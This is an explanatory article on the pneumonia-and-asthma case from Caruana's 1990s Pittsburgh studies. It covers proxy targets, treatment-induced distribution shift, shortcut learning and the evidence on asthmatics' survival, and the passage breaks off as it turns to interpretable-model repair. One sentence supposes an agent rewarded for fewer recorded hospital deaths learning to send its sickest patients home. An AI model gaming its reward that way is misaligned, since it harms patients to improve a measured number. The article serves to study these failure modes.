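# Rich Caruana's pneumonia and asthma case in AI safety and alignment writing

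## What the pneumonia studies did and what they recorded about asthma

In the pneumonia and asthma case, a 1990s program trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The usual account comes from a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which describes a Pittsburgh project for which Rich Caruana had built neural networks. According to the paper, another program in the project produced the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), the "asthma rule". The paper says the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But the project wanted to help doctors decide whom to admit, and a model that scored asthmatics as low risk could have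 kept them from the care that was saving them. The team set aside its neural networks, which were its most accurate models and also the hardest to inspect, and continued with simpler ones. Writers on AI safety and alignment now often use the case as an example, notably Brian Christian in *The Alignment Problem*.

The project's own papers describe the data, models and accuracy figures in detail but contain almost nothing about asthma.

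### A project to keep low-risk patients at home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Michael Fine's team noted in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) that doctors varied considerably in whom they admitted, partly because they were unsure how ill a patient was. Some of the patients admitted could have taken antibiotics at home, which would have been cheaper and more comfortable.

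The Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center set out to identify those people. It brought together physicians from a pneumonia research group and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a 1995 conference paper by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, described the group's ideal model. It would need only a few findings about the patient, and a doctor could work it out on paper. About 1 in 100 of the hospital patients it labelled low-risk would die.

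Logistic regression, the usual statistical method for such a task, was the yardstick. It gives each finding a weight, adds up the weighted findings for a patient, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here each x is a finding (for example, 1 if the patient has asthma and 0 if not), and each b is a weight that the method estimates from past cases. Anyone can see how such a model treats asthma by looking up the asthma weight. If the weight is negative, asthma lowers the predicted risk.

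A rule learner produces if-then statements instead. The one in Pittsburgh, called RL, started with general conditions and made them more specific, keeping a rule if it was reliable enough on the training cases and covered at least one case that no earlier rule had covered. One rule that Ambrosino and colleagues printed assigns low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and another assigns high risk to patients whose systolic blood pressure is below 60. A second program then chose a subset of the rules based on how heavily each kind of mistake was weighted. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, it added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. The weighting of mistakes had a large effect. When the researchers counted a death among "low-risk" patients as 30 times worse than a needless "high-risk" label, the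 rules marked 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of the 1,521 died, which met the clinicians' standard of about 1%.

A neural network is built from many small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a smooth curve. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights until the network's output comes close to the recorded outcomes. The network in the 1997 study had 63 inputs, eight units in a middle layer and one output, with roughly 600 weights. Logistic regression has a single weight for asthma, but in this network the asthma input feeds all eight middle units. Each of them combines it with the patient's other inputs, so the effect of asthma can differ from one patient to the next. Cooper and colleagues noted at the time that it is hard to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the training data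 lack.

### The 1997 study of deaths in hospital

For their 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states, with discharge dates between July 1987 and December 1988. Using inpatient records to guide home treatment required an assumption, which they stated openly. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables from the more than 250 items in each record, choosing those they knew or suspected to be linked to death from pneumonia. One was "has asthma", and asthma also counted towards another, the number of chronic conditions a patient had.

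The records used a zero both for a normal finding and for a finding that the chart did not mention. A patient whose chart omitted their asthma was therefore recorded the same way as a patient without asthma.

The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models were logistic regression, the rule learner, the neural network, two methods that search for networks of probabilistic dependence, a simple Bayesian classifier, a tree of small regressions, and a method that looks up the most similar past patients. To suit the study's purpose, the researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive, first the safest tenth, then the safest fifth and so on up to 60%, and counted how many of them had died.

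The models performed almost equally well. Across the whole range, no model's error rate differed from any other's by more than one percentage point, and for the safest 30% of patients every model had an error rate below 1.5%. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to distinguish logistic regression from each of the other models. The models did differ in size, with one needing nine variables and ten numerical parameters while the neural network used all 46 variables. The group had wanted a model that a doctor could work through on paper, so these results gave it little reason to prefer the network.

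### The 2005 study of dire outcomes

The evidence for the networks comes from a different set of patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used data on 2,287 inpatients and outpatients who had come to five medical institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. Of the 79 dire outcomes among the 686 test patients, 57% did not involve a death.

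The study scored its models by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a dire outcome above a random patient who did not. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every dire case above every other patient scores 1. The test set had 79 dire cases and 607 other patients, which makes 47,953 pairs, so a score of 0.863 means the model ranked about 41,400 pairs correctly, and 0.774 means about 37,100. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a model can have an excellent AUC and still give probabilities that are all too high or too low. It also averages over all patients, so a model could rank one small group quite wrongly with little effect on the score.

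The best model was an average of ten neural networks built with Caruana's techniques. One of these techniques, multitask learning, trains a network to predict several related things at once, on the idea that what the network learns about one will help it predict the others. Here the extra tasks included predicting the length of the hospital stay, its cost, and whether the patient received intensive care. The table shows how this model and three others performed as Cooper and colleagues gave them more training cases.

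| Model | 400 cases | 800 cases | 1,200 cases | 1,601 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask neural networks | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural networks | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.774 |

The 2015 account plainly draws on these figures. Caruana and colleagues wrote that on one dataset the neural net had an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a "wide margin", and the last column gives 0.863 and 0.774. The margin looks less solid in the row for logistic regression, which reached 0.829 with half the training data and then got worse with the rest. A possible reason, based on the 2005 paper, is that the method selected 102 variables when it had all 1,601 cases. If dire outcomes were as common in the training set as in the test set, there were about 185 of them,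 fewer than two per variable, and a regression with so few easily fits noise. At 1,200 cases, the gap between the multitask networks and logistic regression was under 0.04.

The rule learner used 35 rules and scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the best networks' scores. That result is harder to reconcile with the familiar version of the story, in which the team had to choose between an accurate model and a readable one.

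### Where the asthma rule is documented

Caruana and colleagues cited the 1995 paper by Ambrosino and colleagues for the rule learner, but that paper does not contain the asthma rule. It mentions asthma once, in a list of conditions the program received as inputs, and the only rules it prints are the one about age and oxygen and the one about blood pressure. In the 1997 study, the same program generated 738 rules from the same patients' data. The same two rules appear as examples, and asthma again appears only as a variable.

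The appendix to the 2005 paper lists 196 variables, including one for asthma and another for asthmatics who had been in intensive care during the past year. Neither was among the 22 variables in the final rule set, the 102 in the logistic regression, or the 46 selected automatically for a Bayesian model. Asthma may have had some influence through the count of a patient's other illnesses, but no published model from that dataset that used variable selection included asthma as a separate variable.

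The asthma rule very probably came from the data on 14,199 inpatients. The 2015 paper says only that it came from "one of the pneumonia datasets", but the citation is to the inpatient data, and Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a new model on those records. The way outcomes were defined also supports this. In the inpatient data, patients who recovered after intensive care counted simply as survivors. In the 2005 data, admission to intensive care for respiratory failure was itself a dire outcome, so an asthmatic who was saved by that care would still have counted as a bad result.

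The large accuracy gap and the asthma rule, usually told as one story, seem to come from different datasets. On the inpatient records, where the rule probably arose, the networks' AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's by the 2015 paper's estimate, and the 1997 comparison found no clear difference between the two methods.

The three project papers that the 2015 account cites do not document the rule, though it may have appeared in print before 2015. Ambrosino and Buchanan (1999), *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning*, covers rule learning with the help of doctors' knowledge, and the rule would have been an obvious example. Caruana may also have described it in a thesis or a talk. The 2015 wording looks like a paraphrase, because RL's printed rules put a patient in a class (low risk or high risk, alive or expired), while "LowerRisk" compares the patient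 with others. None of the four papers gives the number of patients with asthma or how many of them died, so a reader cannot work out how strong the pattern was.

The evidence for the 1990s episode is a participant's recollection, published about twenty years later, but this is no reason to think that Caruana and colleagues invented the rule. Caruana co-wrote both the 1997 and the 2005 studies, and the 2015 paper acknowledges help with the data and the model from Cooper, the project's informatics lead, and Fine, its pneumonia specialist. A paper on error rates would also probably leave out an odd rule that somebody noticed on a printout.

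Somebody read the asthma rule in the rule learner's output, but Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They reasoned that if the rule-based system had picked it up, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The inference is a good one, because the networks trained on the same patients, had the asthma variable among their inputs, and could represent any pattern that a simple rule can. But "certainly" is too strong, because a network can spread an association over neighbouring variables, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, or apply it to some patients and not to others. They could have checked by switching the asthma input on and off for each test patient and seeing which way the predicted risk moved, but none of the papers reports such a test.

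According to Caruana and colleagues, the logistic regression of the time had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and one could correct this by changing a single weight. They probably meant the 1997 model, since the 2005 model has no asthma weight. The 1997 model kept 20 of the 46 variables, dropping those without a statistically significant link to death, and added nine terms for pairs of variables, none of which involves asthma. It could have contained the pattern only if asthma was among the 20, or more faintly through the count of chronic conditions. Neither the 1997 paper nor the 2015 paper gives the weight, so the claim, like the rule, is plausible but depends on memory.

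### Why the team decided against the networks

One of the project's goals was a clinical trial in which a model would estimate patients' risk before the decision to admit them. The networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues said that the asthma problem alone did not rule them out, because the team knew several ways to repair a network. They could retrain it without the asthmatic patients, remove the asthma variable, or relabel every asthmatic in the training data as a death. Relabeling would reflect the intensive care that these patients had needed, but it would also conflate needing that care with dying.

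The team worried that the neural networks might have learned other patterns as dangerous as the asthma rule. They had found that rule because a readable model happened to contain it, and the networks, being more accurate, had presumably picked up patterns that the rules missed. The 2015 paper gives pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment and so survive more often, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home, and nobody would have seen that pattern written out as a rule. The team therefore went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted the lower accuracy.

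This argument does not depend on the word "certainly". It would hold even if the networks had never learned the asthma rule, because it is about what the team could not check. It is a weaker argument for logistic regression in particular, because the rule learner came so close to the networks on the 2005 data.

There is as little published evidence of the decision to keep networks away from patients as there is of the rule. The complaint about black boxes in the 1997 paper shows that the worry existed then, but the paper does not mention the decision. The 2005 paper reads almost like an argument for using networks. In it, Cooper and colleagues estimated what would have happened if doctors had followed the best network. It would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, of whom five (1.3%) had a dire outcome, on the assumption that they would have fared the same at home as they did under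 the care they actually received. The doctors had sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues scaled this up to American emergency departments and estimated a saving of about $1.5 billion a year. They called the estimate preliminary and said that experimental studies would have to test a model's effect on patients and costs. Their list of assumptions covers whether doctors would follow the model and whether doctors' own skills might decline, but not the possibility that the network had learned something false about a particular group of patients.

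## Why a true pattern was a bad guide to hospital admission

The asthma rule described what had happened to pneumonia patients in hospital, but a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen to that patient at home. Two AI safety labels apply to this mismatch: "proxy objective", for what the model learned to predict, and "distribution problem", for what happens once doctors act on its predictions.

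### The risk predicted and the risk needed

A proxy target is a measurable quantity that people train a model to predict in place of the one that matters for their decision. The models trained on the inpatient data estimated

P(death | features), under the care that patients actually received,

while the admission decision depends on

P(death | features), if doctors treat the patient at home.

Statisticians have formalized this distinction. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues considered treatments that begin after the prediction. Let X be what doctors know about the patient at the start, T the time until the bad outcome, and t the end of the period of interest. The "ignore treatment" risk is P(T ≤ t | X), which counts bad outcomes whether or not the patient received treatment along the way. The "hypothetical" risk is P(T* ≤ t | X), where T* is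 the time until the bad outcome if treatment never starts. An effective treatment makes the ignore-treatment risk lower than the hypothetical risk, so a doctor who confuses the two will treat too few people. Van Geloven and colleagues argued that only the hypothetical risk can inform a decision to start treatment.

Estimating a treatment's effect requires, among other things, that some patients of every kind went without the treatment. This condition is called positivity. If the treatment is hospital care, the inpatient records don't meet it for any kind of patient, because everyone in them was in hospital.

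The Pittsburgh researchers knew this. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they needed, that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low probability of death at home. Two years earlier, Ambrosino and colleagues had warned that a model built from these records really predicts "low risk for inpatient mortality". They listed the same assumption as a limitation, along with another, that patients at low risk of death would also do well in other ways, such as recovering from their symptoms and returning to normal activity. In both papers, the researchers promised to follow up with data that included outpatients.

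If asthmatics did well because of intensive care, they are a counterexample to the assumption. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) went further and wrote that the assumption turned out to be false, citing the asthma case. Their source is the 2015 paper, in which Caruana and colleagues wrote that asthmatics have "much higher risk (if not hospitalized)" but gave no figure.

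Outpatient data would have helped but not solved the problem. Cooper and colleagues planned models that separately predict a patient's outcome in hospital and at home. But doctors choose whom to send home, and the asthmatics they send home are presumably the ones who look least ill. A model trained on those patients would underestimate the danger of sending other asthmatics home. The 2024 paper gives a real example of this kind of error, from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk built on data from more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the figure to 8%. It would be a mistake to tell her to stop taking the medication, because people who take it probably have a history of high blood pressure that the model leaves out.

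### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Deaths under historical care | Deaths at home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Other patients | 11% | 12% |

Logistic regression works in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). With asthma as the only feature, its weight is the difference in log odds between patients with asthma and the others. In the historical data, this is

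ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.11 / 0.89) = −2.944 + 2.091 ≈ −0.85

and for treatment at home it is

ln(0.20 / 0.80) − ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −1.386 + 1.992 ≈ +0.61.

In the data, asthma predicts a lower risk of death, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to count it as a reason for admission. Sending 1,000 asthmatics home would raise expected deaths from 50 to 200, while sending home 1,000 other patients would raise them from 110 to 120.

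The model's weight of −0.85 is statistically correct for the records. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would confirm it, and a million more records would only make the estimate more precise.

This can also put asthmatics outside the average group at risk. For example, a patient's other findings might suggest a 2% risk in hospital. The asthma weight reduces that to about 0.9%, which is below the clinicians' 1% standard for sending a patient home. If the odds ratios in the table hold for this patient, the risk at home is about 4%.

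The example also shows the limits of repairing the model by changing its asthma weight. A weight of zero would give asthmatics the same predicted risk as everyone else, 11%, although their risk at home is 20%. A positive weight is better, but the value of +0.61 would have to come from a doctor's judgement or other data, because nobody could calculate it from the inpatient records.

### What changes when doctors act on the model

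Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the situations in which people use it. The pneumonia case involves an unusual kind, because the patients can stay exactly the same. For patients with features x, the recorded death rate is

P(death | x) = h(x) · r_hospital(x) + (1 − h(x)) · r_home(x)

where h(x) is the share of them whom doctors admit, and the two r terms are their death rates in hospital and at home. (This assumes that doctors choose using only x.) In the invented example, h is 1 for asthmatics in the training data, and their death rate is 5%. If doctors follow the model and send them all home, h falls to 0 and the death rate rises to 20%. Neither the disease nor the drugs have changed. The treatment policy has, and it changed because of the model.

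A shift in the patient population is a different problem, in which some kinds of patient become more or less common, as when a hospital begins to serve an older town. The Pittsburgh models would have faced this too, because they were trained on inpatients but meant for everyone who arrived with pneumonia, including people doctors already sent home. But a change in the mix of patients would not by itself raise the 5% to 20%.

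On Caruana's account, patients received intensive care because they had asthma, so under the old policy having asthma really did improve a pneumonia patient's chances. The problem therefore also differs from ordinary confounding, in which some third factor causes both the feature and the outcome, as a history of high blood pressure probably did in the New Zealand model. Adjusting statistically for background differences between asthmatics and other patients would not remove asthma's effect.

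"Proxy objective" can also suggest an agent that pursues the wrong goal, which does not describe the pneumonia models. An agent rewarded for reducing recorded hospital deaths might learn to send its sickest patients home, where their deaths would not count. The pneumonia models took no actions and were not rewarded for discharging patients. They predicted each patient's risk of death, and the danger came from the plan to use that prediction to decide whom to admit, a decision it did not fit.

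Using predictions to choose treatments changes the practice on which the predictions depended, a general problem that van Geloven and colleagues call the prediction paradox. The model can still appear accurate while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for advanced cancer. A hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital denies treatment to the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC rises.

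In the asthma case, a harmful model's AUC falls instead. The paper shows this mathematically for a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one yes-or-no treatment, where everybody used to receive a helpful treatment and doctors now keep it for high-risk patients. With 1,000 asthmatics and 1,000 other patients from the invented example, a model that ranks asthmatics as safer has an AUC of 0.60 under the old policy and 0.41, worse than guessing, once the asthmatics are sent home. Monitoring would reveal the error, but only after people had died. In a real hospital, where asthmatics are a small minority and the model uses dozens of other features, the fall in AUC could be too small to notice.

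Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if doctors treat each group as before, or if the change in treatment doesn't affect the outcome. Calibration means that, for example, 5% of the patients given a 5% risk die. They concluded that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong for the pneumonia project, which was looking for patients whose outcome didn't depend on being in hospital. Checking calibration among the patients sent home would directly test the 1997 assumption. The model in the example would fail this test for asthmatics, because their predicted risk was 5% and their death rate was 20%.

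The best test would be a trial. Cooper and colleagues ruled out assigning patients to hospital or home at random, because some very ill people would end up at home. They proposed randomising the clinicians instead, so that some had the model's advice and others did not. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommended nearly the same design 26 years later. Even this trial could miss the asthma problem if the researchers looked only at overall deaths. Suppose one in 40 patients has asthma and the model's only effect is to send all of them home. In a group of 10,000 patients, deaths would rise from about 1,085 to about 1,122, or from 10.9% to 11.2%, a difference that chance could easily hide. The researchers would have to look at asthmatics separately, so they would already need to suspect that the model's advice might be wrong for them.

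More recent work makes the same distinction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes one approach to allocating liver transplants, which is to predict how long each patient would survive without one and give priority to those who would die soonest. The equivalent for pneumonia is to predict each patient's risk without hospital admission. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) instead uses a model that takes the prediction itself as an input and estimates what will happen once that prediction has been made. This requires records of past predictions and the outcomes that followed, which the Pittsburgh group could not have had before anyone used its models. The paper also shows that the same trained model can lead to different outcomes under different decision rules.

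### A good model for an insurer

Whether the asthma rule is an error therefore depends on what the model is for. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but said it needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. He had made the same comparison in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017).

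An insurer forecasting next year's pneumonia deaths among its customers should assume that asthmatics will keep getting their usual care, because deducting the benefit of that care would make the forecast worse. The company MediQual collected the inpatient records for a similar purpose, to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were.

The example suits a life insurer better than a health insurer, though. A health insurer pays for intensive care, so an asthmatic who survives because of it may be one of its more expensive customers, and a model that predicts deaths does not measure that expense. The model would also stop being safe if the insurer used it to decide which hospital stays to pay for, because the insurer would then be changing the treatment policy, just as a hospital would.

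### Was intensive care really the reason?

Caruana and colleagues presented the intensive-care explanation as a fact but gave no figures to support it. None of the 46 variables in the inpatient study records intensive care, so the models could not have been used to test the explanation. When their new model also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, they wrote only that they "suspect" the reason was earlier and more aggressive care. In his 2017 slides, Caruana added that asthma patients often seek care sooner, and wrote that collecting the correct data for asthma would be unethical.

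The pattern has good support from later studies. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) used records of all hospital stays in Switzerland from 2002 to 2010 to compare 2,700 pneumonia patients who had asthma with 2,700 who had no chronic lung disease, matched for age, sex and month of admission. In hospital, 1.4% of the patients with asthma died, compared with 4.8% of the others. The difference in log odds is about −1.27, which is larger than in the invented example. An American study led by Joe Zein of the Cleveland Clinic looked at patients in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. According to Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017), the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for those with asthma, after statistical adjustment.

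Age may account for some of the pattern in raw data. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014) found that asthmatics with pneumonia were younger than other patients and had similar outcomes. But age cannot explain the Swiss result, because the patients were matched for it. It probably doesn't fully explain the pattern in the Pittsburgh data either, because the 2015 model had a separate curve for age and still gave asthma a negative score.

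The evidence on intensive care fits poorly with the usual explanation that asthmatics did better because they went straight to intensive care. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) covers 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Among the asthmatics, 11.2% needed intensive care or died, against 19.8% of the other patients. If asthmatics had been going straight to intensive care, their percentage should have been higher than that of the other patients. Influenza is not the same as pneumonia, and British hospitals in 2009 may have used intensive care differently from American hospitals in 1988. Still, the study shows that asthmatics can do better without going to intensive care more often.

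*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found a similar pattern among critically ill people with severe sepsis. After adjustment, those with stable asthma died at about two-thirds the rate of those without asthma over 28 days. Patients having an asthma attack did worse, with about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although the range of uncertainty was wide (1.35 to 11.97). Comparing only critically ill patients removes much of the difference in access to intensive care, but not all of the bias. If doctors admit asthmatics to intensive care when they are less ill, asthmatics there will look healthier than the other patients. The difference between patients with stable asthma and those having an attack also suggests that a single yes-or-no variable for asthma combines people at very different levels of risk.

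Steroids are another possible explanation. Many asthmatics inhale them daily, and Dusemund and colleagues suggested that this might limit inflammation in the lungs, but their database had no information on medication. In the British influenza study, steroid use before admission helped explain the better outcomes, but the benefit appeared only in asthmatics, according to a summary in *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection*. Terraneo and colleagues found that inhaled steroids made no difference to asthmatics' outcomes. *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* also found no link between inhaled steroids and deaths among 473 pneumonia patients with asthma or other chronic respiratory diseases, but only ten of them died, too few to rule out a link.

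Asthmatics may also reach hospital earlier, or doctors may admit them with milder illness. Dusemund and colleagues tested the earlier-care explanation indirectly by looking at heart failure, another condition that brings patients under close medical attention. Pneumonia patients with heart failure died more often than their matched controls (12.5% against 9.4%), so close attention alone did not seem to protect patients. But they conceded that doctors might mistake pneumonia for a heart problem in these patients and treat it late. Myles and colleagues found evidence against the milder-illness explanation, because asthmatics were as likely as other patients to have pneumonia on admission and more likely to have serious trouble breathing.

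Misdiagnosis is harder to exclude. Both the Swiss and the Pittsburgh researchers identified pneumonia by diagnosis codes, and some asthmatics coded as having pneumonia may instead have had an asthma attack, which is less likely to be fatal. Dusemund and colleagues acknowledged that coding errors were possible but could not measure them.

These explanations would all produce the same negative weight in the inpatient data, but they have different consequences for a patient whom a model sends home. If steroids or the biology of asthma protect people, they are still protected at home, and the asthma rule may be fairly safe. If asthmatics arrive at the hospital earlier in their illness, antibiotics at home may be enough for many of them. But if hospital care kept them alive, or if some of them were having asthma attacks that needed hospital treatment, sending them home could be fatal.

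## Whether the asthma rule is a learned shortcut, and how it can be found

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The asthma rule seems to fit, because it held for hospital patients but could have failed if doctors had used it to send asthmatics home. However, it differs from standard examples of shortcuts in ways that affect how anyone could find or fix it.

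### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the 4,000 training images, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify these images perfectly, but it did so by the location of the shapes and ignored what they looked like. When the researchers placed the shapes anywhere on the canvas, its accuracy fell to 51%, which is about chance.

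The definition depends on the difference between held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut does well only on held-out data, while what Geirhos and colleagues called the intended solution (here, looking at the shape) does well on both.

They did not cite the asthma case, and neither did three later reviews: *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* by Steinmann and colleagues (2024) and *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* by Bell and Wang (2024). All four works on shortcuts and spurious correlations use a different medical example, which is easy to confuse with the asthma case because it also involves pneumonia. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning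 in Biology* (2021) does tell the asthma story, but as a warning against reading too much into a model's predictions.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

That example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). They tested whether neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays still work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images were labelled positive, than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

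A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 overstated how well it did within each source, since the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Much of its apparent skill probably came from telling the hospitals apart. A model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined set.

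To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is consistent with a network that uses the hospital as a clue.

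A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, though most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital. Ye and colleagues wrote that pneumonia models rely on these tokens. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the images highlighting the token came from the network that identified hospitals, not from a pneumonia model.

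### How well the label fits the asthma rule

If the task is to decide whom to admit, and if asthmatics did better because of their hospital care, the asthma rule meets the definition of a learned shortcut, because it holds for new patients from the same hospitals but fails when doctors stop giving asthmatics the same care. A medically relevant feature such as asthma can still be a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) treats age as a possible shortcut for models that read chest X-rays, although age clearly matters to health. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) lists treatment patterns among the signals that models of health records may use instead of the disease itself.

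The label "shortcut" fits the asthma rule less well because the training data did not support a better alternative. The network that sorted stars from moons could have used shape, which would have classified its training images just as well as position, and the X-ray networks could have used the lungs. But the inpatient records did not show what happens to asthmatics at home, so a better algorithm or more records of the same kind would have led to the same rule. In his 2017 slides, Caruana similarly attributed the problem to the data and training signals, not the learning algorithm. The case also falls outside the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, in which the intended solution always does well on held-out data. On the pneumonia records, the intended solution would have done worse than the asthma rule.

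Researchers often call the same problem a "spurious correlation", but that term fits no better. In statistics it means a correlation without causation, but on Caruana's account asthma did cause better survival, because patients with asthma got better care. Steinmann and colleagues called a correlation spurious if the feature is not relevant to the task. Asthma is relevant, but the model treated it as a sign of lower risk, which is the wrong direction for an admission decision.

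Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 judged correlations by whether they were causal. Most of the others used one or more of four looser standards. The table shows how each standard applies to both medical cases.

| A model should use patterns that… | Papers | Hospital clue in X-rays | Asthma rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold on unseen data | 126 | Fails at new hospitals | Probably holds at new hospitals, but fails if care changes |
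| are relevant to the task | 104 | Fails | Passes |
| do no harm | 80 | Fails if doctors miss pneumonia because of it | Fails if doctors use it to send asthmatics home |
| a human would use | 53 | Fails | Fails, because doctors see asthma as a danger |

Testing at another hospital revealed the X-ray networks' shortcut, but it probably would not have revealed the asthma rule. Swiss asthmatics in hospital with pneumonia also died less often than other patients, so a model that had learned the rule from American records could have looked accurate in Switzerland too. Zech and colleagues warned that models relying on common medical practice "may even generalize well but ultimately have limited clinical utility". In one of their examples, a network learns to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the chest tube that doctors insert to treat them. This works wherever doctors use tubes, but the network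 may miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who do not have a tube yet. The chest tube example is closer to the asthma rule than the hospital clue is, although that network could at least have learned to recognise the collapsed lung.

Calling the asthma rule a shortcut is defensible but somewhat misleading. The term suggests that the model learned an easy pattern when a better one was available, and that data from more hospitals would have corrected the rule.

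### Why ordinary testing misses the rule

The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so testing on them could only confirm the asthma rule and would have penalised a correction. Suppose one in 40 of the 4,352 test patients had asthma, or about 109 people, and they died at the rates invented for the earlier example (5% in hospital and 20% at home). A model that correctly gave the risk at home would predict about 22 deaths among these patients. The records would show about five, so the corrected model would look much less accurate than the original.

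The same happens with rankings. In the earlier example, ranking asthmatics as safer gave an AUC of 0.60 on the historical data. Reversing the order lowers the AUC to 0.40, even though the reversed order is correct for patients treated at home. Caruana wrote in his 2022 slides that the model gets high accuracy on the test set for predicting such things.

### Reading the model and repairing it

Caruana's remedy is to train a model that people can read and then have experts correct it. Caruana and colleagues used a GA2M, short for "generalized additive model with pairwise interactions":

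g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

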